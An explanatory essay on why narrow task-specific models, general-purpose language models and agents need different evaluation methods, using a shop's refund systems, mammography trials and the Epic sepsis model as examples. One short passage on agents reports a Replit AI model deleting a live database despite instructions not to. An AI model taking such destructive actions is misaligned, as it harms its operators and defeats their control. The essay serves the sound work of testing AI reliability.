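# Why general-purpose language models and narrow task-specific models need different evaluation approaches

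## The three kinds of system and the questions a test must answer

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring and forecasting how an AI system behaves so that people can decide whether and how to use it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it in roughly these terms and includes the system's effects on society. For much of the field's history, engineers wrote a program to do one thing, such as playing chess or recognising printed characters, and then checked how well it did it. The language models behind chat assistants are harder to evaluate this way because their developers do not train them for any one job and their users find thousands of uses for them. Software that lets these models take actions adds a further difficulty, because a mistake can then be a payment already sent to the wrong person rather than an answer the customer can ignore.

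### Three kinds of system

A task-specific model turns one defined kind of input into one defined kind of output, such as a scan into a cancer risk score. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers start with a task and express it as training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct outputs (the "ground truth"). Training adjusts the model until it reproduces those outputs, in the hope that it will also get new inputs right. Because the task is defined before the model is built, testers know what the model should do, what kind of input it will receive and what a right answer looks like. They usually check it with a held-out test, which uses cases that the developers kept out of training.

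A general-purpose model has no end task of this kind. Its developers train it by self-supervision, which means they hide words in ordinary text and have the model predict them, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained this way develops an internal representation of language that it can use for summarising, translating, writing code and many other tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Predicting words is also a task, and evaluators can score it, but hardly anyone buys a language model for that purpose.

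An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a database or a payment system, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that agents are useful because they act autonomously, but that this also makes their failures harmful. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An evaluator who read the assistant's messages without checking the database could have missed the damage.

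These kinds of system overlap. A company can fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it only sorts requests into two categories. Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose, because it runs on the same internal representation and fine-tuning only modifies a model that already worked. That rule makes sense for regulation, which is their purpose, but a tester has more latitude. If the tuned model only ever receives refund requests and returns one of two labels, the tester can sample refund requests and score the labels, as with any other classifier. The model's wider training starts to matter when it receives something unusual, such as a request that contains instructions addressed to the model. Chat models and agents also overlap, since a chat model that can query an order database is already a rudimentary agent.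 How people use a system therefore usually matters more to the choice of test than how its developers made it.

A shop could use all three kinds of system to handle refunds. A classifier could mark each request as eligible or not, based on the order date, the type of item and the customer's reason. A chat model could answer customers' questions about refunds, and an agent could look up orders and pay refunds. The chat model and the agent may well run on the same underlying model.

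### Capability, reliability and fitness for purpose

Suppose a supplier tells the shop that its system got 90% of test requests right. The owner may conclude that the system can handle refunds, that it will do so reliably, and that the shop can start using it. These are separate claims, and the score is good evidence only for the first.

Capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". "Reliably" rules out lucky guesses but leaves open how often the system will fail in daily use. The framework separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model may fail a question it could have answered had the wording been clearer, so a failed test is rather weak evidence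 that a system cannot do something. A model may also pass without having the capability because the test questions were in its training data, a problem that most developers do not track or disclose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, with failures that stay within known bounds. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an international standard that defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. Two systems can have the same average accuracy but differ in reliability. Suppose two systems each get 90 of a shop's 100 refund requests right. One fails on the same ten requests every time, all involving gift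 cards, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. If the shop runs the whole set twice, the first system gets 90 requests right both times, while the second should get only about 81 right both times (0.9 × 0.9 × 100). The shop can send gift-card requests to a clerk and leave the rest to the first system, but it can't do the same with the second because nobody can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong.

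Rabanser and colleagues break reliability into four parts, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result;
- robustness, or whether performance holds up when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether the system's stated confidence is a guide to when it will fail;
- safety, which they use narrowly for a limit on how much harm a failure does.

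They hold that all four are independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its range. A system that wrongly rejects every refund request, for example, is perfectly consistent, so a shop that measured only consistency would learn very little.

A system is fit for purpose if it does a stated job well enough, for stated users and conditions, at an acceptable risk. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of its intended use. Validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's own requirements. A model developer who has never heard of the shop can verify many things but cannot validate the refund system. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough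 for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that runs alone. The shop's classifier could be fit for purpose while a clerk reviews its marks and unfit once the shop lets those marks trigger payments, even if the model and its score stay the same.

Some of the confusion arises because different groups use the term "capability evaluation" to mean different things. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use evaluations to learn whether a system is safe to deploy, whereas the firms that adopt AI want to know whether it can automate a particular task. A shop owner who reads a developer's capability evaluation may therefore not learn whether the system can do the task the shop needs done.

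### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

Before there were chat assistants, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2014) argued in *AI Evaluation* that specialised systems need task-oriented evaluation and general systems need ability-oriented evaluation.

In task-oriented evaluation the tester wants to know how well a system does a given task. Hernández-Orallo's notation makes clear what that takes. Let M be the set of problems that make up the task, and let R(π, μ) be the performance of system π on problem μ. Results can vary from run to run, so the tester works with the expected value, E[R(π, μ)]. The average performance is then

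Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over every problem in M and p(μ) is the probability that problem μ comes up. In the shop, M is the range of refund requests it might receive and p is how often each kind arrives. Say that 70% of requests concern clothing, where the classifier marks 95% correctly, and 30% concern electronics, where it marks 80% correctly. Its average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 90.5%. If electronics rose to 60% of requests, the average would drop to 86% although the classifier had not changed. A tester who cares more about the weak spots can replace the average with the minimum over M, the worst-case performance, which for these two groups is 80% whatever the mix.

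Everything in the formula depends on M and p, and nobody can specify these for a general-purpose model. This is essentially why Hernández-Orallo tied the second kind of evaluation to general systems. He observed that assistants and household robots have no single application, and that their users adapt them to a variety of tasks the designers never saw. A tester therefore needs to know what such a system will bring to the next task. Hernández-Orallo called this an ability, and defined it as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car. Testers cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from results on many tasks, then use it to explain or predict results on others.

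A high total score across many tasks doesn't show that a system can handle a new one. Hernández-Orallo illustrated this with what he called the big-switch approach, in which a robot carries a separate program for each game, recognises the board in front of it and starts the right program. The robot would do well on any collection of games its builders had prepared for and be helpless at the next one. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, his later chapter for the OECD, adds a case from history. Chess programs became superhuman in the late 1990s, but AI took another twenty years to reach human level at Go, and did so by a completely different approach. Observers could infer little about Go from success at chess. Hernández-Orallo also wrote in 2014 that no single system did, or could learn to do, all the tasks AI had mastered. That describes the field much less well now that general-purpose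 models exist, and his argument matters more because these models do meet tasks that no tester foresaw.

The weak point of ability-oriented evaluation is the inference from test results to abilities, and from abilities to performance on a new task. Hernández-Orallo conceded that this kind of evaluation is much harder than task-oriented evaluation and that some proposals for it might lead in the wrong direction. *Just aware enough* (2026), which applies the distinction to tests of awareness in artificial systems, warns against reading too much into isolated successes at tasks, but acknowledges that it is still unclear what evidence would justify the wider inference. There is also no agreed list of abilities to measure. Wang and colleagues, who are more sceptical, describe the link between capability tests and real tasks as often tenuous, partly because prompts and fine-tuning can change a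 model's behaviour so much. They would rather have regulators look at particular applications.

The disagreement matters less where the job is already known. The shop can test its chat model directly on refund questions, without measuring its abilities first. A developer who releases a model to millions of users cannot test every use, and has to rely on some inference of the kind Hernández-Orallo had in mind. He allowed for a gradual view, with classes of task that run from the specific to the general.

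Evaluators follow more than two approaches. Burden and colleagues surveyed over 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms, meaning groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions.

| Paradigm | What evaluators want to find out | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | How systems compare on the same standard set of instances (single questions, cases or jobs) | 57% |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour holds up | 14% |
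| Construct-oriented | Which underlying abilities or traits account for the results | 12% |
| Evals | Whether a system behaves harmfully, often under deliberate provocation | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Whether behaviour stays within guaranteed bounds | 8% |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a few papers belong to two paradigms. They are also rough, since Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety and suspect that benchmarking is overrepresented. Even so, the methods in the smallest group come closest to measuring what a shop owner would want to know.

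### What "it works" means for a refund system

The classifier works if its marks agree with the shop's refund policy on the mix of requests the shop actually receives, with few enough errors of each type. The type of error matters because a wrong "eligible" costs the shop the price of an item, while a wrong "not eligible" may lose it a customer. The shop can use its staff's past decisions as the correct answers, but any mistakes the staff made will then count as correct too.

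The chat model has no single right output. A customer who asks about returning boots after one wearing could get a dozen different good replies. The model works if customers understand the policy correctly and know what to do next, including customers who write badly, leave out the order date or change the subject halfway through. A reply that promises money the shop does not owe is a failure however well it reads. An accurate reply that most customers misunderstand is also a failure for the shop's purposes.

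A test of the agent should check the shop's records after it has finished. The right amount should have gone to the right customer, once, and nothing else should have changed. Researchers at Princeton University check customer-service agents against similar constraints, including correct transaction amounts, identity verification and no unauthorised modifications. The test should also check the steps the agent took, because an agent that pays a correct refund without checking who is asking got it right only by luck. The agent also has to get this right repeatedly, including when the order database stops responding midway and a careless second attempt would pay the customer twice. When it cannot complete a refund properly, it should stop and hand the case to a clerk before any money moves. A shop could tolerate an agent that passes one request in ten to a clerk, but not one that refunds the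 whole day's orders once in a thousand requests.

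## Testing a task-specific model on a sample of its one task

The refund classifier is the easiest of the shop's three systems to test, because it has only one task and the owner can draw a sample of that task. Researchers test medical models the same way, and they have run enough of these tests, on enough patients, to show where the method goes wrong.

### From past cases to a score

The tester first writes down what counts as an input and what counts as a right answer, which includes deciding awkward cases, such as whether an order with two returned items is one request or two. The tester then draws a random sample from the requests the shop actually receives. Each kind of request appears in the sample roughly in proportion to how often the shop receives it, so nobody has to list every kind in advance and estimate its frequency, as Hernández-Orallo's formula would otherwise require. Leaving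 out requests that lack an order date would make the sample less representative of the shop's real requests.

The sampled requests have to stay out of training, since a model can memorise its training examples and score well on them but still fail on new ones. Overlap is easy to miss. If a customer sent three nearly identical emails about one pair of boots and two of them went into training, the third is hardly a new case. Testers can avoid this by keeping each customer's (or patient's) records entirely in training or entirely in the test set, or by training on older cases and testing on later ones. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 95% and with unrelated errors, tests them all on the same 1,000 requests and reports the best score. That score will be about 96.3% on average, which is 1.3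 points too high because of luck.

The tester then runs the finished model on the held-out cases and compares its outputs with the known answers. Suppose the shop does this with 1,000 requests and gets these results:

| | Marked "eligible" | Marked "not eligible" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really eligible | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Really not eligible | 20 | 280 | 300 |

The classifier got 960 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 96%. Testers usually also report sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly identifies. If the shop treats "eligible" as positive, the sensitivity is 680/700, or 97.1%, and the specificity is 280/300, or 93.3%. The shop needs both figures because the two types of error have different consequences. Reporting both matters even more when positive cases, which in medicine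 are those with the disease, are rare. If 7 women in 1,000 at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be 99.3% accurate but have a sensitivity of zero.

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". A lower threshold catches more positive cases but raises more false alarms. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the shop or the hospital should judge rather than the model's developer. The tester should set the threshold on a separate set of cases before the final test, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't use the test set to pick the best of 20 versions.

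Researchers often compare models by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the AUC averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use. Two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold a programme does use.

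### Why a sample is enough

A thousand past requests can stand for the shop's future ones on one condition, which is that the future requests come from the same population. Each test request is then a random draw, like a ball from an urn, and elementary statistics gives the likely error. If a share p̂ of n independent cases came out right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is roughly

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

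For the classifier, p̂ is 0.96 and n is 1,000, so the square root is about 0.0062 and the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The interval runs from about 94.8% to 97.2%. If the shop repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The tester doesn't need to know how the classifier works, and the interval is the same whether the shop later handles ten thousand requests or ten million.

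However, the tester has to quadruple the sample to halve the margin of error, and a figure based on only part of the sample is less certain than the overall result. The specificity of 93.3% comes from only 300 requests, so its interval is about 90.5% to 96.2%. Even very large tests have this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on scans from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). For the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, few of whom had cancer, the study could establish only that the system's sensitivity was somewhere between equal to the first human reader's and 16 points below it.

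The formula breaks down when the model makes no errors at all, because it then gives a margin of zero, and nobody should believe that a clean run proves perfection. The rule of three covers this case. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which that chance drops to 5%, so the tester solves

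(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. The trials must be independent, so running one easy request 3,000 times would show only that the classifier can handle that request.

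### Targeted, well scoped and reproducible

Wang and colleagues argue that tests of task-specific models have three properties that policymakers came to rely on when they wrote rules for AI audits. The tests are targeted, because evaluators can measure the same stated objective that developers trained the model towards. They are well scoped, because evaluators can define the inputs the model will receive and limit its use to those. They are reproducible, because different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and metrics should get the same result.

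Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations of general-purpose models lack a clear target, a limited scope and reproducibility. Without an end task to test, evaluators choose something broad, such as reasoning, and write scenarios to represent it, typically as multiple-choice questions. The scope is open because the same model may write children's stories and draft legal documents. Testing the model by itself also leaves out the users and institutions that determine whether it does harm, an omission that Selbst had earlier named the "framing trap". Wang and colleagues apply this objection to S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was capable of causing critical harm. Results are hard to reproduce because two evaluators who choose different but sensible prompts or fine-tuning can disagree about the same model.

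The point about reproducibility is the least convincing of the three. Two evaluators who agree on the model version, prompt and settings can repeat each other's test closely enough, though they can't assume the result will hold for a different prompt. Once a firm uses the model for a single job, the test also has a defined target and scope again, at least in part. The argument is strongest against a test of the bare model that is supposed to cover every use.

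Task-specific models don't have these properties automatically either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that technical and institutional problems remain, and the medical evidence suggests that they can be large. A model may receive inputs that its test didn't cover, and its developers and users may disagree about the target.

### Distribution shift

The statistics above apply only to the population from which the test sample was drawn. Distribution shift is the difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use, and a larger sample from the old population does not reduce it. If the shop starts selling furniture, its interval of 94.8% to 97.2% still describes accuracy only on the old mix of goods.

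Kelly and colleagues set a screening system's threshold using data from 2015 and 2016, the same period as the scans in their main study. In 2023 they ran the system at 12 London screening sites, on 9,266 cases, without letting its outputs affect care. After about two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. In live use, that would have meant calling back many healthy women for further tests. Yet the AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old scans. The system still ranked suspicious scans above normal ones, but the scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged too many.

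When the researchers raised the threshold, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The older data had contained a possible warning, because the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer scanner model, against 6.3% on the same manufacturer's older model. The newer model accounted for only 4,692 of the older cases, so a tester who looked only at the average could easily have missed the difference. Monitoring such a system after launch is also hard because cancer is rare. The London sites found just 73 cancers during the study. If the system had caught 90% of them, the margin of error would still have been about seven percentage points either way.

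Differences between places can matter as much as differences between years. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of mammography models, covering over 1.2 million examinations, and found an average AUC of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.92. The prediction interval, which is the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was wider, from 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic about to buy such a model should care about this wider range because it runs from mediocre to excellent performance, and the clinic can find out where the model falls only by testing it on its own patients.

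Models that perform equally well on the test can also perform differently after a shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the same training data and design. Which model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. These choices don't affect the test score but can substantially affect performance in a new setting. The paper contrasts this with a more familiar explanation for failure, in which the training data conflict with what people want from the model in use. If that conflict were the only cause, models that differ only in these arbitrary choices should fail in the same way, but often they don't.

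Suppose the shop trains two refund classifiers and both score 96%. One has learned to work out an order's age from its date. The other uses the order number, which has worked just as well because order numbers have always risen over time. Then the shop installs new software that restarts the numbering at 1. The second classifier treats every new order as years old and rejects it, while the first still works as before. The tester could not have found this difference with any held-out sample of past requests, but could have found it by changing the order numbers on some test requests and keeping the dates the same. Order numbers don't affect eligibility, so changing them should not affect a classifier's score.

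A new version of the model raises a similar difficulty even when the cases stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial mammography model that grades scans from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. There was practically no difference for cancers that appeared between screenings. An update would therefore change the workflow of a clinic that uses the score to decide which scans need a second look. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) state as a general rule in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same.

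### Wrong labels and the Epic sepsis model

A held-out test compares the model's outputs with labels, the recorded answers that count as correct. If the labels are a poor stand-in for what people want to know, the model can score well and still be of little use. Even a reasonable choice of label can change the result a lot. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, Google's system had a sensitivity of 91%. When they added the cancers that came to light over the following 39 months, the same model's sensitivity on the same scans was 54%. The second figure is the better measure for a programme that aims to find cancer early, but it should be compared with the 44% that the first human readers achieved by the same count.

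The best-known failure of this kind involves a model built to give early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, built the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so sampling error was hardly a concern.

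Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested the model independently at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and they compared those scores with a definition of sepsis that combined official surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

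The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold in the study, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Those counts imply that its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was about 83%, and about one alarm in eight was correct. The model classified roughly 80% of stays correctly, while a rule that never raised an alarm would have classified about 93% correctly. A warning would have helped most in the cases where doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified 183 of these, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

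Much of the gap came from the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and it can do so partly from signs that they already suspect it. University of Michigan's later *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this reading, reporting that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before a patient's tests and treatment.

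Singh and Epic disagreed about the target, meaning what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. This case is a good reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' claim that the targets of task-specific tests are self-evident. Results also varied across other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

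In 2022, Epic released a second version, which addressed several of these criticisms and which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It still performed well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

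The sites still differed, however. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. The study also had to exclude some patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know that the model was unreliable for them.

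Testing a model already in use creates a further problem with labels. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong, Currey and their co-authors were aware of this, and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

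### The MASAI trial and fitness for purpose

A mammography model could pass every test so far, on local patients, with sound labels and a well-chosen threshold, and a clinic still wouldn't know whether using it makes women better off. Radiologists might ignore its marks, or trust them too much and look less carefully. Old scans can't show this because nobody acted on the model's output at the time. Google's system, for instance, flagged 25% of the women in the NHS data who went on to develop cancer between screenings, but it marked the exact spot in only 58% of those cases. Nobody can know how many of the tumours doctors would have found if they had called those women back.

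To measure a model's effect on patients, researchers have to use it on some patients and not on others, and compare the results. The MASAI trial did this in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to how the scans were read.

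Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by those without it, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents these earlier findings from the trial alongside the latest ones. Finding more cancers isn't automatically good, since some small tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which appear between two screenings after the first found nothing. If AI support led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, this rate should rise.

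The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse ("non-inferior") if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that criterion. Because the interval also includes 1, the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI support, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity and specificity with AI support describe radiologists and software working together, so they are not comparable with those of a model tested alone.

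For a programme that wants to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, this is direct evidence of fitness for purpose, but it has limits. Sánchez points out that the trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours, so the effect on both is unknown. When Ciurescu and colleagues pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials, the increase in detection shrank to 13%, and the interval around it included no increase at all. MASAI also tested one version of one system in one country's programme, and the trouble with thresholds in London suggests that other programmes might not get the same result. England is now running its own trial at 30 sites, which The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes as the largest of its kind.

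The shop could run a small version of the same experiment. For a month, it would randomly assign each refund request to a clerk who sees the classifier's mark or to one who doesn't, then compare the money wrongly paid out, the complaints and the time spent. The trial might show that clerks who see the marks stop reading the customers' reasons, which the shop could not have learned by testing the classifier on held-out requests. Researchers have run comparable trials of chat models with users.

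## Splitting a general-purpose model into skills and estimating its abilities

The developer of the shop's chat model cannot test it the way the shop tests its refund classifier, because the chat model has no single task to draw test cases from. Evaluators usually divide what a general-purpose model does into skills, such as arithmetic or following instructions, and test each skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Some then use the scores to estimate a smaller number of underlying abilities.

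Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a single question from a broad benchmark may require factual recall, language comprehension and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score does not show which of these has improved.

### From a list of skills to a table of scores

Evaluators begin with a list of skills, which they often borrow because no agreed list exists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) took its categories from an earlier test suite where possible and grouped the remaining benchmarks by what their creators said they measured.

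Each skill then needs at least one benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which was intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models solve grade-school math word problems and are scored on whether their final answer exactly matches the stored one.

The evaluator also has to specify the prompt and the settings. A prompt template turns each question into the text the model receives, and it may include a few solved examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* lists other conditions that evaluators should record, including the tools the model can use, the maximum length of its output, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is.

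These choices can change the result. When Desai and her co-authors compared their zero-shot rankings with few-shot rankings of the same models, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others that required models to write short answers in an exact format. The comparison covered only three models, so the figures are rough.

Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer, and 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and his co-authors reviewed used exact matching for at least some of their questions. For summaries or advice, evaluators rely on human raters or use another language model as a judge. The judge should not come from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to give their own output higher scores.

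Finally, the evaluator combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Hernández-Orallo's formula for task-oriented evaluation weights each problem by how often it arises in use, but here the weights depend on which benchmarks the evaluator chose. If a suite has four mathematics benchmarks and one translation benchmark, mathematics gets 80% of the weight in the average, even if most users want translations.

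In 2022, researchers at Stanford University turned this procedure into a standard suite for testing many models on many tasks, called HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). HELM grouped some of the tasks under target skills such as reasoning. Besides accuracy, it reported measures such as fairness and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. An early version of its data covered 34 tasks, and Desai and her co-authors count 51 benchmarks and 142 models in a later version.

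Developers now publish long tables of benchmark scores when they release a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 rows of language benchmarks for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 43 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A two-point difference between two developers' scores on the same benchmark may mean nothing, because rerunning the same prompts can change a score by one to three points, and changing the test software can change it by more than five.

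### Knowing an answer and admitting ignorance

Even a row with an apparently clear label can combine two skills, such as recalling a fact and admitting when it can't be recalled. Ordinary accuracy doesn't separate them, because it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong guess.

On its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, the testing firm Artificial Analysis separately reports how often a model guesses on the questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

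Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%. On the other 40, the first model gives a wrong answer 59% of the time (about 24 questions) and responds "I don't know" to the remaining 16. The second gives a wrong answer 4% of the time (about two questions) and responds "I don't know" to the remaining 38. When the first model gives an answer, it is right about 72% of the time, compared with about 97% for the second. The shop would much rather use the second model for questions about its refund policy, since a customer who is told "I don't know" can ask a clerk.

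Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing but still merges the two skills into one score. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, the model with 60 right and 24 wrong would score 36, and so would a cautious model with 38 right and two wrong. The shop can tell the two models apart only if the evaluator reports right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Whether benchmarks measure the skills they name

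Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of it. An argument that the design captured what users wanted was enough to count as evidence. Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately.

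The review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their questions. This undermines the statistics that work well for the shop's classifier, because a confidence interval describes the population the questions were sampled from, and a benchmark made of whatever questions were easy to obtain has no such population. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

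Desai and her co-authors tested construct validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings of the models should resemble each other more than they resemble a knowledge benchmark's ranking. The researchers set aside eight benchmarks that had technical problems or almost no spread in scores. Among the rest, the reasoning benchmarks agreed with the knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Summarisation was the only capability that the results distinguished from the others.

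Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. This might mean that some are poor tests, or that "bias" covers several unrelated things.

Test format also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared skill did (regression weights of 0.275 versus 0.138). A multiple-choice reasoning test therefore seems to measure, in part, how well a model handles multiple choice.

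A benchmark's label can be misleading about which ability it measures. BBQ, for example, is labeled a benchmark of social bias. One of its questions describes a woman and a man who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

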